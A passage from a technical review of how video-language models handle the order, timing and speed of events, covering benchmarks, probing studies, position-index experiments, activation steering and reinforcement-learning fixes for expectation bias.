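Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the low temporal scores to event priors. That explanation fits best when a model describes a reversed action as if it ran forwards, and less well when a model fails to mention a cut, because the model hasn't named any expected event in place of the missing footage. Models also don't overlook everything unusual. Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly all the spatial anomalies, even though an aeroplane superimposed on a living room is at least as surprising as a missing ten seconds.

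Sparse sampling is a plausible alternative explanation. A person watching continuous footage sees a sudden jump at a cut, but a model that receives one frame per second gets a jump between every pair of consecutive frames, so the cut may not stand out if the person on screen has barely moved. At that rate, five shuffled seconds amount to about five frames. Scenes from a different video should be much easier to detect after sampling, but REVEAL combines all the temporal anomalies into one score, so we can't tell whether models did better on those.

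Models may also treat cuts as normal editing, but that can't easily explain most of the failures. Cuts are common in films and online videos, so "no" is a defensible answer when the question is only whether a video contains anomalies. For cuts, however, the last question asked about temporal irregularities and gave abrupt cuts as an example. A model that had detected the cut but treated it as normal could have mentioned it then, and even a partial mention counted. This reasoning assumes that the models took the question literally.

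Noticing an absence may be hard in itself. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that leading language models often failed to detect what was missing, and suggests this is partly because a gap gives the model nothing to attend to. A model could fail in this way without expecting any particular event.

The scores come only from altered videos, so they don't show how often a model would report a cut in an intact one. A model that always claimed to see an abrupt cut would report every real cut. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.6% may therefore include guesses prompted by the wording of the last question.

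### Rare events that really happened

Footage of real but unusual events avoids the problems that editing creates. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, *EventHallusion*, partly because they thought reversed videos looked too unlike natural ones. They collected about 400 short online videos in three groups. The first group shows a rare event throughout, such as people standing in a traffic lane while a car drives along the pedestrian crossing. The second mixes common and rare events, such as a woman paddling and then falling off her board. The third shows ordinary events but is paired with misleading questions. For the first two groups, three annotators had to agree that the event was uncommon.

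For the fully rare videos, yes-or-no questions ask whether a more common event happened, such as a car waiting while people cross. GPT-4o answered 83% of these correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 61%. On the misleading questions, they scored 100% and 96%, while the open model ShareGPT4Video scored 7%. The correct answer in both groups is "no", so a model that always said "no" would get everything right, and the scores partly measure how readily a model disagrees.

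Asking for a description avoids that problem. GPT-4o correctly described the event in 59% of the fully rare videos and 42% of the mixed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 50% and 40%, and the best open model, VILA, in 20% and 18%. People answered almost all the benchmark's questions correctly. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested two models on objects alone, and both recognized them about as well as people did, so poor object recognition probably isn't the main cause of the errors. But GPT-4o and Gemini were given only eight frames per video, which might not include the moment when someone falls off a board.

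Later scores are hard to compare because researchers combine the two tasks differently. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) averages 409 yes-or-no answers and 302 descriptions into a single score, with GPT-5.6 Luna judging the descriptions. Averaged this way, GPT-4o's 2024 results come to about 73%, although it scored 92% on the yes-or-no questions alone.

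*VADER* (2026) reports 65.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 63.6% for LLaVA-Video-7B and 60.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B before any correction. The last two scores match 260 and 246 correct answers out of 409, so they probably cover only the yes-or-no questions. In 2024, the best open model scored 64.8% on those questions. *CounterVid* reports 72.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on altered videos, possibly on a different scale. These later results come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the leading models of 2026 describe rare events.

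## Do models also guess when an event happens and how long it lasts?

Events have usual times as well as a usual order. In short home videos, people tend to open a door near the start and leave the room near the end. A model that has learned this could give a plausible time for either event without finding it in the footage.

Researchers can check whether models guess an event's timing with a task called *video temporal grounding*. The model receives a video and a description, such as "person pouring coffee into a cup", and must predict when the event starts and ends. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true time spans divided by their union, the total time the two cover. If a model predicts 0 to 10 seconds and the event runs from 2 to 12, the spans share 8 seconds and cover 12, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. Most studies count an answer as right if its score passes a threshold,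 often 0.5 or 0.7, and report the share of right answers.

A fixed guess can do well on this score if events cluster in time. With a threshold of 0.5, "0 to 10 seconds" counts as right for any ten-second event that starts in the first 3.3 seconds. In a 30-second video, such an event could start anywhere in the first 20 seconds, so the guess would be right one time in six if starting times were evenly spread. If half the events started in the first three seconds, the same guess would be right at least half the time.

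### Predictors that never see the video

*Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (Otani, Nakashima and colleagues, 2020) examined two datasets that are still in use. Charades-STA contains home videos of about 30 seconds, filmed from short scripts, and ActivityNet Captions contains YouTube videos of about two minutes. Events in Charades-STA tend to start at the very beginning and last about a fifth of the video. The verb in the description narrows the time further, because "open" usually occurs near the start and "leave" often occurs near the end.

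The researchers built three predictors that received no frames. The first used the most common times in the training data, the second also used the first verb of the description, and the third was a neural network that took the whole description as input. With a threshold of 0.5, random times were right for 10.8% of descriptions on Charades-STA and 13.6% on ActivityNet. The verb-based predictor beat several trained models on Charades-STA, and the neural network came close to the best published result on ActivityNet.

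Otani and colleagues also cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, so that the labelled times no longer matched the events. On ActivityNet, the leading model 2D-TAN gave exactly the same answer as it had for the unshuffled video for 67.9% of descriptions. Another model, SCDM, scored much lower on shuffled Charades-STA videos, so it was using the pictures there, but its ActivityNet score hardly changed.

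Even people score poorly on these datasets, because they disagree about where an event begins and ends. A randomly chosen annotator matched the official times in 42.8% of cases on Charades-STA and 35.4% on ActivityNet, compared with 39.7% and 44.8% for 2D-TAN. The model had the advantage over people of having learned the usual times from the training data.

### When the usual timing no longer holds

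Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, rearranged the same two datasets to remove this advantage. They ranked the events by how common their start and end times were, and used roughly the rarest 20% as a separate test set. A second test set kept the usual timing. On ActivityNet, a predictor that only sampled from the common times was right for 13.6% of events with usual timing and 0.1% of events with unusual timing.

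The table shows four trained models at a threshold of 0.7. The scores include a small deduction for the distance between the predicted and true start and end times.

| Model | Charades, usual timing | Charades, unusual timing | ActivityNet, usual timing | ActivityNet, unusual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDM | 30.8% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 9.3% |
| DRN | 26.7% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| 2D-TAN | 25.0% | 11.8% | 27.4% | 9.1% |
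| CTRL | 11.9% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% |

CTRL compares the description with one short window of video at a time, so the usual timing has little influence on it. Its score still fell on ActivityNet, probably because the unusual set leaves out events that fill more than half the video, which are the easiest to locate. This may also explain some of the drop in the other models' scores on ActivityNet. The Charades results are better evidence of a timing shortcut, because its unusual set tends to have longer events, which should be easier to locate.

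These four are specialized models trained on one dataset at a time, not video-language models. Researchers now also test newer methods on the unusual Charades set, as in *Matching in Context* (2026).

### Moving the event

*Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems built on language models, using clips cut from Charades-STA videos so that the event fell at a random point in each. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 63.1% for the paper's own model, UniTime-SP, from 70.1% to 51.3% for Mr.BLIP, from 48.7% to 37.0% for TimeSuite and from 28.5% to 14.7% for VTimeLLM. This method adds no splices, and the event takes up more of the shorter clip, which should make guessing easier. The drops therefore suggest that all four models relied partly on where events usually fall, though UniTime-SP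 still found most of the events.

In *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead moved each event within its own video. They kept the event's frames in order and shifted them to a position that overlapped the old one by 20% on average. They also reworded each description three ways. The next table covers 707 events from Charades-STA, with a threshold of 0.5. Its last two columns include only events that the model had located correctly in the original video.

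| Model | Right on the original | Consistent after rewording | Finds the event after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 85.7% | 71.7% |
| TimeChat | 30.5% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 74.3% | 32.8% |
| VTimeLLM | 27.3% | 83.2% | 26.9% |
| Video-LLaVA | 9.4% | 80.8% | 30.3% |
| VideoChat2 | 7.2% | 74.5% | 13.7% |

Rewording the question rarely changed the answer, but most models failed to track the event when it was moved to a different time in the video. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better than the rest. GPT-4o received ten frames per video, or about one every three seconds, while Gemini received one per second. This difference in sampling may explain part of the gap.

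A model could fail after the move because splicing the video disrupted its predictions or because it repeated its old answer. To distinguish these, Jung and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's answers before and after the move. The overlap was 0.77 for VideoChat2 and 0.80 for Video-LLaVA, compared with 0.36 for Gemini, so the first two mostly repeated their old answers. The researchers suggest that such models rely on what the description implies about timing. But a model that gave much the same time for every description would produce the same pattern, which seems quite possible for VideoChat2 because it located so few events to begin with.

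Further training gives a better indication that models learn a dataset's timing. When Jung and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA to locate events in the source dataset, it found 45 of every 100 events in the original videos, up from 14. But the number it found both before and after the event was moved rose only from 5 to 9. TimeChat improved from 31 to 56 on the original videos, but only from 6 to 11 on both versions. Most of the gain disappeared when the event moved, as it would if the models had mainly learned the usual times. The models may also have trouble with spliced footage, which could explain some of the lost gain.

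The models were also poor at checking their own correct answers. They had to say whether the event took place in the span they had just named, and some of the questions used mismatched descriptions. On Charades-STA, the open models were right 23% to 53% of the time, GPT-4o 62% and Gemini 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Evidence about timing is weaker than evidence about order. Tests of order often record whether a model's wrong answer matches what usually happens, but tests of timing mostly record only whether the model still answers correctly. The timing tests also include no model newer than mid-2025.

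### Other reasons for a wrong time

Some of the official times are wrong. *TimeLens* (2025) reports that a manual check of three popular datasets found inaccurate times for 34.9% of the Charades-STA events. Several open models scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original labels. On the corrected Charades labels, at a threshold of 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1%, ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B (53.4%) and GPT-5 (42.0%). The open models may have learned the original annotators' habits, but the comparison doesn't test this. The corrected scores also come from ordinary videos, so they don't show what these models would do if an event happened at an unusual time.

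A model may also find the event but state its time incorrectly. In *Your VLM Already Knows When* (2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions about parts of the video instead of giving a start and end time. With the same models and frames, accuracy on Charades-STA rose by 28 to 50 percentage points. Du, Duan and colleagues found in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026) that some internal components of a model focus on the right part of the video even when the stated time is unreliable. They used this signal to crop the video and ask again, which improved the average overlap score of MiMo-VL, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 by up to 3.5 points.

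These results make it risky to treat a wrong time as evidence of expectation bias. A model that handles timestamps poorly might default to a typical time, but it might also write the wrong number for some other reason.

### Learned timing or a favourite position?

Some models understand a clip better when it appears at certain points in a video, whatever the clip shows. *Video-LevelGauge* (Xia, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models by placing the same clip at ten positions among nine other clips of the same type, in videos that averaged about seven minutes. The models normally received six frames of the test clip at every position, so sampling can't explain a difference between positions.

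For each position, the researchers divided the model's accuracy by its accuracy on the clip alone. The gap between the best and worst positions was 12.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did worst in the middle. It was 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which did best at the start, and 3.7 for LLaVA-Video-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least position bias overall.

This is not an event prior, because the questions are about things like text, objects and counts, and the clips have no usual place in the combined video. But it could look like one in a localization test. A model that overlooks the middle of a video will miss an event moved there, even if it has learned nothing about when such events usually happen.

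To separate position bias from learned timing, a researcher could test a model on videos of people opening doors and people leaving rooms, with each event sometimes early and sometimes late. A model with a position bias would favour the same part of the video for both events. A model that had learned when these events usually happen would be better at finding early openings and late departures. When it made errors, it would place late openings too early and early departures too late. The averages from Li and colleagues and from Jung and colleagues combine all kinds of event, so they can't show which pattern occurs.

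### Playback speed and duration

Changing a video's speed may barely change the model's input. Suppose a model takes 32 frames from every video. If someone speeds up a 20-second clip to 10 seconds, the 32 frames still show almost the same moments, and only the timestamps, if the model receives any, are different.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, avoid this problem by showing two copies of a clip at once and asking whether one runs faster, slower or at the same speed. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on ordinary captions and questions, and it got 33.7% of 540 speed questions right, where guessing gives 33.3%. It gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed version 89% of the time. Yet the video encoder's output contained the information needed, since a simple classifier using that output answered correctly about 87% of the time.

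In another of their tests, a clip plays twice in a row at different speeds, so the motion speeds up or slows down halfway. Existing open models, including Qwen3-VL, scored between 19% and 52%, where guessing would again score 33.3%. Luan and colleagues also found poor scores on speed questions. These results show that models often ignore speed, but not that they assume a typical one, because nothing about two copies of the same clip makes "faster" more likely than "slower".

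Judging whether a single clip runs at its natural speed requires an event prior, because footage of someone walking looks sped up only to a viewer who knows how fast people walk. In *The Pulse of Motion*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a specialized model to estimate from the motion how many frames a clip contains per second of real time. They also tested general vision-language models and found them very unreliable. But estimating a frame rate is an unusual request, so failing at it is weak evidence of whether a model would describe a sped-up event as normal.

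The videos in *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) could provide more natural test clips. The paper used changes in the pitch of the soundtrack to find more than 8,000 speed changes in videos, then trained a detector to recognize such changes from the pictures alone. A video-language model could be asked about the same clips with the sound removed.

None of these speed tests includes questions about how long an event lasted when its duration was unusual, so they don't show whether models report a typical duration. Researchers could test this by filming someone brushing their teeth for 15 seconds, then slowing the footage so that the brushing lasts 30 or 60 seconds. A model that follows the clip should double its answer each time, while one that relies on its event prior might keep answering two minutes. Adding unrelated footage before and after the brushing shouldn't change the answer. If the answer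 increased, the model would probably be estimating from the length of the whole video.

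## Is the order of events never registered, or registered and then overruled?

When a model describes a reversed clip of a melting candle as ordinary melting, it may never have registered that the candle grows (an encoding failure), or it may have registered the growth but given more weight to what candles usually do (a prior override).

Sethuraman and colleagues argue that an encoding failure needs changes early in the model, such as a vision encoder that compares frames with one another, whereas an override might respond to a correction in the later layers of the language model. (A *layer* is one step in a fixed series of calculations that update every token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28.)

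A model could also register the order of events and then lose it for reasons unrelated to expectation. So finding the order early in a model but not later isn't enough to show that expectation overruled it.

### Looking for playback direction inside a model

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations while leaving the model unchanged. If a probe can distinguish forward clips from reversed ones, the activations contain some information about playback direction, whether or not the model uses it.

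Sethuraman and colleagues trained such probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using forward and reversed versions of 1,300 clips. The clips last 5 to 15 seconds and show processes with a clear direction, such as pouring, melting and assembling. Both versions of a clip went into the same set, either the 2,200 training videos or the 400 test videos, so the probe couldn't score well by remembering a scene.

| Where the probe looks | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
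|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% |
| Projector | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% |

With 400 test videos, the last two scores are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The researchers conclude that the model registers playback direction but that its later layers override this information with learned expectations.

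They contrast this with camera motion, which they class as an encoding failure. A four-option probe (25% chance) scored 39% at the encoder and between 33% and 37% in the language model. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because 39% is well above chance with 320 test clips, so the encoder does supply some information about camera motion. By layer 26, the camera probe is also further above its chance rate than the playback probe is.

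### Has the signal disappeared, or moved?

The encoder and projector probes received a summary of every moment in the clip, in order, while the language-model probes received only the last video token. Sethuraman and colleagues therefore base their argument on the drop in probe accuracy within the language model, from 68% at layer 9 to 51% at layer 18.

The layout also helps explain the encoder's score. Each moment has a fixed place in the probe's input, so the probe can compare early frames with late ones even if the encoder has not, for example by checking whether a glass is fuller at the end. The researchers found no attention between different moments inside this encoder, beyond an initial step that blends neighbouring pairs of frames.

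Han and colleagues got only 50.7% from the same encoder with a probe that pools all the visual tokens and ignores their positions. They used different clips, but the two results are consistent if the encoder describes each moment separately and only the token sequence carries the order of events. The language model still receives that sequence, so it could compute the order even though the encoder hasn't.

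Inside the language model, the last visual token can include information from every earlier frame, but it comes from the end of the clip. The final frame alone may reveal whether the clip runs forward or in reverse, since a forward clip of someone filling a glass ends with a full glass and a reversed one ends with an empty glass. Some of the 68% at layer 9 could therefore come from that frame rather than from the order of frames. A probe given only the final frame would show how much.

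Another possible reason the signal fades from the last visual token between layers 9 and 18 is that the question's tokens have already picked it up. Shi and colleagues traced the signal's path in the same model by blocking attention between groups of tokens, five layers at a time, and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention between frames lowered it most around layer 10, and blocking the question's tokens from attending to the frames lowered it most around layer 15. When they removed all the frame tokens from layer 20 onwards, accuracy on TempCompass's multiple-choice questions hardly changed (66.5% before, 66.6% after).

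That last visual token also comes before the question and can't attend to it, so its state is the same whether the user asks about the order of events or the colour of the walls. To learn why answers go wrong, a researcher would do better to probe the final token of the prompt and compare clips the model gets right with clips it gets wrong.

A linear probe can also miss information stored in a more complicated form, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the signal does disappear, that doesn't show an event prior replaced it. If one had, the signal should fade more in reversed clips that look impossible, such as a candle growing, than in clips that look ordinary in either direction, such as a drawer opening or closing. The published averages combine both kinds, so they can't show whether this happens.

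### Losing the order before the language model

Han and colleagues show that a system can lose playback direction even when expectation plays no part. They trained probes on several vision encoders and tested them on the clips that Matta and colleagues had used to compare models with people. Two V-JEPA encoders, which model change across frames, reached 85.0% and 88.8%, close to the human score of 89.2%. Another video encoder, InternVideo2, reached 81.1% after its first stage of training but only 49.5% after a second stage that aligned it with language. After the second stage, direction was still readable from the encoder's middle layers but not from its output.

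The projector can also lose the information. Han and colleagues connected the first-stage encoder to a language model with different projectors and trained each combination to judge playback direction. With a Q-Former, which condenses the video into a fixed number of learned summary tokens, accuracy stayed near 50%. A projector that kept the moments separate reached 95.1%, and one that merged them across time reached 91.8%. With a quarter as many tokens, these two fell to 92.0% and 78.8%, respectively.

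Half the training clips ran backwards, so training gave the models no reason to favor "forwards". The differences between projectors must therefore come mostly from how much information about the order of events each one passes on. Where that information is lost, a prior about how events usually unfold might still supply the answer, but it wouldn't have overruled anything the model had registered.

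### When frames and position indices disagree

Position indices normally match the order of the frames. Rahman separated the two to find out which one a model follows. For a clip of four frames, the inputs look like this:

| Input | Frames, in the order received | Position indices |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Reversed clip | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Conflict | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

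In the conflict case, the model receives the frames in reverse order, but each frame keeps its index from the original clip. If the background turns from pink to blue in the original, the model receives the blue frames first, even though their indices still place them after the pink ones.

Rahman scores each answer twice, against the correct answers for the original clip and the reversed one. "Blue to pink" indicates that the model followed the frames as they arrived, and "pink to blue" that it followed the indices. Any other answer suggests confusion. Scoring only against the original answer would show a drop in accuracy, but not whether the model had followed the reversed frames or become confused.

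The table gives results for two kinds of TVBench question whose answers flip predictably when the clip runs backwards. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on questions about moving objects and 50% of the time on questions about scene changes.

| Model and question | Reversed clip: reversed answer | Conflict: reversed answer | Conflict: forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, moving objects | 63% | 61% | 6% |
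| Qwen3-VL-8B, moving objects | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B, moving objects | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B, moving objects | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, scene changes | 78% | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scene changes | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2-4B, scene changes | 78% | 13% | 88% |
| Molmo2-8B, scene changes | 78% | 15% | 85% |

Qwen3-VL's answers mostly followed the frames, while Molmo2's followed the indices. Molmo2 described the reversed clips fairly well when the indices agreed with them. The two inputs differ only in their indices, so the indices must have caused Molmo2's forward answers.

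Molmo2's design makes this less surprising. Its visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so a frame's place in the sequence matters little except through its index. The model therefore processes the conflict input much like the original clip.

An event prior can't explain most of these forward answers. On TempCompass questions about changing attributes, the three Molmo2 models gave the forward answer 89% to 97% of the time in the conflict condition. On ordinary reversed clips, where only the prior favours that answer, models gave it about 30% of the time. PerceptionLM-1B showed no bias towards forward answers on ordinary reversed clips, but gave them 72% of the time in the conflict condition.

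The evidence that Qwen3-VL follows the frames is weaker on TempCompass. In the conflict, the 8B version gave the forward answer to 55% of the attribute questions. Rahman attributes this to questions that a model can answer from a single frame, since reversing the clip doesn't change their answers. On questions that the model had needed several frames to get right, the 8B version gave the reversed answer more often than the forward one by 24 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. For the 4B version, the difference was about 1 point.

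Position indices can't explain the forward answers that models give to ordinary reversed clips, because the indices in those clips match the order in which the frames are shown. But Rahman's result affects how to interpret experiments that rearrange frames inside a model. If the frames keep their old indices, a forward answer that looks like expectation bias may come from the indices instead.

### Where does a model get the order from?

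Shi and colleagues had introduced the same conflict earlier and reached a different conclusion. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the conflict lowered the probability of the right answer by 15.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Reversing the indices while leaving the frames in place lowered that probability by less than 2 points on every type of question. They concluded that the model gets order mainly from *causal attention*, the rule that a token can draw only on earlier tokens.

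Under this rule, the last frame can summarize the whole sequence, and other tests fit this account. When the question's tokens could draw only on the last frame, the probability of the right answer usually fell by less than 2 points. When they could draw only on the first frame, it fell by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions. The pattern flipped when the video was reversed.

Rahman's results for Qwen3-VL broadly agree, although reversing its indices reduced accuracy more, by 5 to 6 points on TempCompass. But Molmo2's visual tokens don't follow the rule, and reversing the indices of ordinary clips cut its accuracy on attribute questions from about 97% to between 31% and 46%.

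PerceptionLM complicates matters because it uses causal attention but still tends to rely on the indices. Qwen3-VL also encodes position more elaborately than the other two families, and all three differ in their training, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most. But it shows that "the model registers order" can describe quite different mechanisms, and a fix for one may do little for another.

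### Why one signal grows while another fades

Rahman's probes seem to contradict those of Sethuraman and colleagues. Rahman trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-4B to identify a frame's position in the sequence. Its accuracy rose from 27% at layer 3 to 84% at layer 20, compared with about 10% for guessing. Frame order therefore becomes easier to read through the middle layers, roughly where playback direction faded in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

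But the two probes measure different things. A frame's place is like a page number. If someone binds a book backwards and then numbers the pages, the numbers still run from 1 upwards, and only the text shows that the order is wrong. Similarly, a model can register that a picture comes fifth without registering that the candle in it has grown. When Rahman shuffled the frames, the probe still identified their new places about 80% of the time, but their original places only about 1% of the time. To detect playback direction, a model has to combine the frames' places with what the pictures show.

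The two studies also used different models and read different tokens. Rahman averaged the activations of all the tokens in each frame, whereas Sethuraman and colleagues read only the last visual token. Each frame's place in the sequence could well become clearer in one set of activations while direction becomes less clear in another.

Rahman also found that the model builds this information over successive layers. When the indices ran backwards but the frames didn't, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was only 18%. Copying the correct activations into layer 3 didn't help. By layer 8, the probe's accuracy had fallen to that of the uncorrected run, because the later layers still used the reversed indices.

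Neither probe tests whether a model registers that serving came before cutting. A probe that did would have to identify which of two events came first, in clips that sometimes follow the usual order and sometimes don't.

### How a question can outweigh the video

The wording of a question can lead a model to answer with what usually happens even when it has processed the video. To measure this, Sethuraman and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same prompt with a real video and with a black one. They used KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. A value of 0 would mean that the probabilities were the same with either video.

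They repeated this with increasingly leading prompts. The neutral prompt asked what was happening in the video. The most leading one asked for the last action and listed familiar steps, from beating eggs to serving.

| Prompt | KL divergence, real and black video | Attention to the video at the first answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.27 | 24.6% |
| Weak suggestion | 2.06 | 21.6% |
| Strong suggestion | 2.24 | 20.1% |
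| Assertive | 0.48 | 11.8% |

When random noise replaced the real video, the divergence was 1.98 with the neutral prompt and 0.10 with the assertive one. The video clearly affected the answer to the neutral prompt, so the model had registered something from it. The much smaller effect under the assertive prompt therefore looks more like the prompt outweighing the video than the model failing to see it.

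The comparison is flawed because the neutral prompt is open-ended and the assertive one is multiple-choice. An open-ended answer can start in many ways, and is likely to start differently for a black screen than for a real video. A multiple-choice answer will usually start with one of four letters, so the video may have less effect on it. A multiple-choice prompt listing steps with no usual order would show how much of the drop comes from the familiar sequence.

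Sethuraman and colleagues call the video "causally inert" under the assertive prompt, which seems too strong for the black-video result. If the figures use natural logarithms, that result's divergence of about 0.48 is equivalent to one answer's probability falling from 90% to 44% on a two-option question. The noise result is closer to no effect, equivalent to a fall from 90% to 72%. Both figures come from a single model and apparently from a single real video. They also reflect everything the video shows, so they don't isolate what happens to the order of events.

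Wording can affect a model's answer independently of any expectation about events. *From Vision to Language* (2026) found that two models strongly favoured captions containing "before" over captions containing "after", even when they received no video. A model with this bias could register the right order and still report the wrong one, even if neither order was more usual.

### Strengthening the signal

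Probes show what information can be read from a model, but not whether the model uses it. *Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect by changing the signal and checking whether the answers change.

Researchers gave three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B) 50 pairs of forward and reversed clips, with yes-or-no questions whose answers change when the clip is reversed. At each layer, they compared the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt for the two versions. The difference grew through the middle layers, peaked in the mid-to-late ones and then shrank. It stayed much smaller when the question was whether the video was filmed indoors or whether a week has seven days.

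In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe's ability to detect the order of events in the last visual token fades, but the model hasn't lost the order, because reversing the clip has a strong effect at the end of the prompt in the mid-to-late layers.

In one example, a middle layer favoured the correct answer for a reversed clip, but later layers switched to the answer for the forward clip. This is consistent with an override, although one example doesn't show how common overrides are. The way the difference shrinks in later layers is also ambiguous, because the last layers prepare the next word, which may no longer require all the detail that led to it. Comparing pairs that a model answers correctly with pairs that it gets wrong would show whether errors are more common when the difference shrinks more.

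To test whether the signal matters, Shin and colleagues added it back in the later layers:

new state = old state + strength × layer weight × (state for the clip − state for its reversal)

They took the difference in brackets from the layer where it peaks. They also ran the test with the sign flipped, which subtracts the signal. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, with changes in percentage points.

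| Question about | Accuracy before | Signal added | Signal subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of an attribute | 77.2% | +6.6 | −36.3 |
| Order of events | 75.8% | +3.9 | −27.4 |
| Direction of movement | 59.1% | +2.3 | −12.6 |
| Speed | 59.2% | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Action | 94.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 |

The changes are mainly on questions whose answers depend on order. This is good evidence that the signal influences the model's answers, and that in some cases the model had registered the order, but too weakly to determine the answer. The net gain equals 29% of the errors on attribute questions and 16% of the errors on questions about the order of events. The remaining errors could have other causes, including encoding failures, or the added signal may have been too weak to correct them.

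The gains don't depend much on compensating for the signal's fading. Adding the signal in proportion to its normal strength at each layer raised overall accuracy from 73.4% to 75.6%. Adding it equally at every layer gave 75.4%, and adding more where it is normally weaker gave 75.1%. Amplification may help a weak signal whether or not later layers had suppressed it.

On AoTBench's playback-direction tasks, the method left all three models at 50.0% and 51.6%, the scores that most open models get by giving the same answer every time. Either the three models hadn't registered the direction in a usable form, or the added signal couldn't overcome their bias toward one option.

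None of this shows that the competing influence is an event prior. With a reversed candle clip, the added signal would push the model away from its answer for the ordinary version, so the method could in principle counteract expectation bias. But the scores above combine TempCompass's reversed clips with its other videos, so they don't show whether the method helped more on the reversed clips than on their originals. If it did, that would be much better evidence that the model had registered the unusual order and expectation had outweighed it.

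## Can training or changes at answering time make models follow the clip?

Many attempts to reduce expectation bias retrain a video-language model by *reinforcement learning*. The model answers practice questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On ordinary footage, this reward has the same weakness as a benchmark score, because a model that answers from its event prior can score as high as one that follows the clip. Training then does not penalize the model for relying on its prior.

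Results from Du and colleagues fit this argument. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on a mixture that included about 21,000 video questions, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. Based on their DyBench totals, before training the 4B model scored 22 points lower on the altered videos than on the originals, and the 8B model scored 21 points lower. After training, the gaps were 23 and 21 points. Rewarding correct answers did almost nothing to close the gap, though expectation is only part of its cause.

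### Rewarding a different answer for the reversed clip

ArrowRL, which Xue and colleagues introduced in June 2025, adds a second reward. For each training question, the model gives eight answers to the original clip and one to the reversed clip. Each of the eight then earns:

reward = similarity to the correct answer + 0.5 × (1 − similarity to the answer for the reversed clip)

For multiple-choice questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For open-ended answers, such as descriptions, a separate language model rates similarity between 0 and 1. In one example, a hand puts a piece of cheese on a table, and the model describes the reversed clip as someone picking cheese up. A vague description of the original clip as someone "arranging" cheese scores 0.6 for differing from that description. One that mentions "placing" the cheese scores 0.8, so it earns 0.1 more after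 the weighting.

Many questions have the same answer whether a clip plays forward or backward, so ArrowRL drops the second reward term when the model's answer for the reversed clip is very similar to the correct answer for the original. This rule also removes the term where the bias is strongest. If the training clip shows a candle melting and the model also describes the reversed clip as melting, the rule treats the question as one that doesn't depend on direction. The term can still help when the reversed clip is the training example, because "melting" is then the wrong answer and also matches the model's answer for the other direction. Such examples are possible because ArrowRL's training data include human captions for both directions.

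The next table shows accuracy before and after training. The first three score columns come from AoTBench, where guessing gives 50%, 50% and 39.3%. Guessing gives about 33% on TVBench and 16.7% on Vinoground's strict score.

| Model | Playback direction (UCF101) | Choose the caption | Order-sensitive questions | TVBench | Vinoground, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 51.6 → 57.4% | 62.4 → 66.1% | 46.2 → 53.2% | 48.9 → 49.9% | 14.8 → 17.6% |
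| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.6 → 72.6% | 62.3 → 68.8% | 44.3 → 51.1% | 48.6 → 51.5% | 14.4 → 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 → 54.8% | 66.6 → 69.6% | 49.6 → 58.8% | 54.7 → 56.2% | 16.4 → 27.2% |

Qwen2-VL-7B's 21-point gain on playback direction is weak evidence for the second reward's effect, because that reward didn't apply to this task. The models were also trained on the same task with videos from the same collection. The second reward did matter on other tasks. When Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B without it, the model scored 63.7% at choosing captions, which is lower than before training, and 52.3% on the order-sensitive questions.

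Vinoground is a better check on whether the gains carry over, because it pairs natural, unreversed videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from chance level to clearly above it. The other two models gained less, and all three gained only 1 to 3 points on TVBench.

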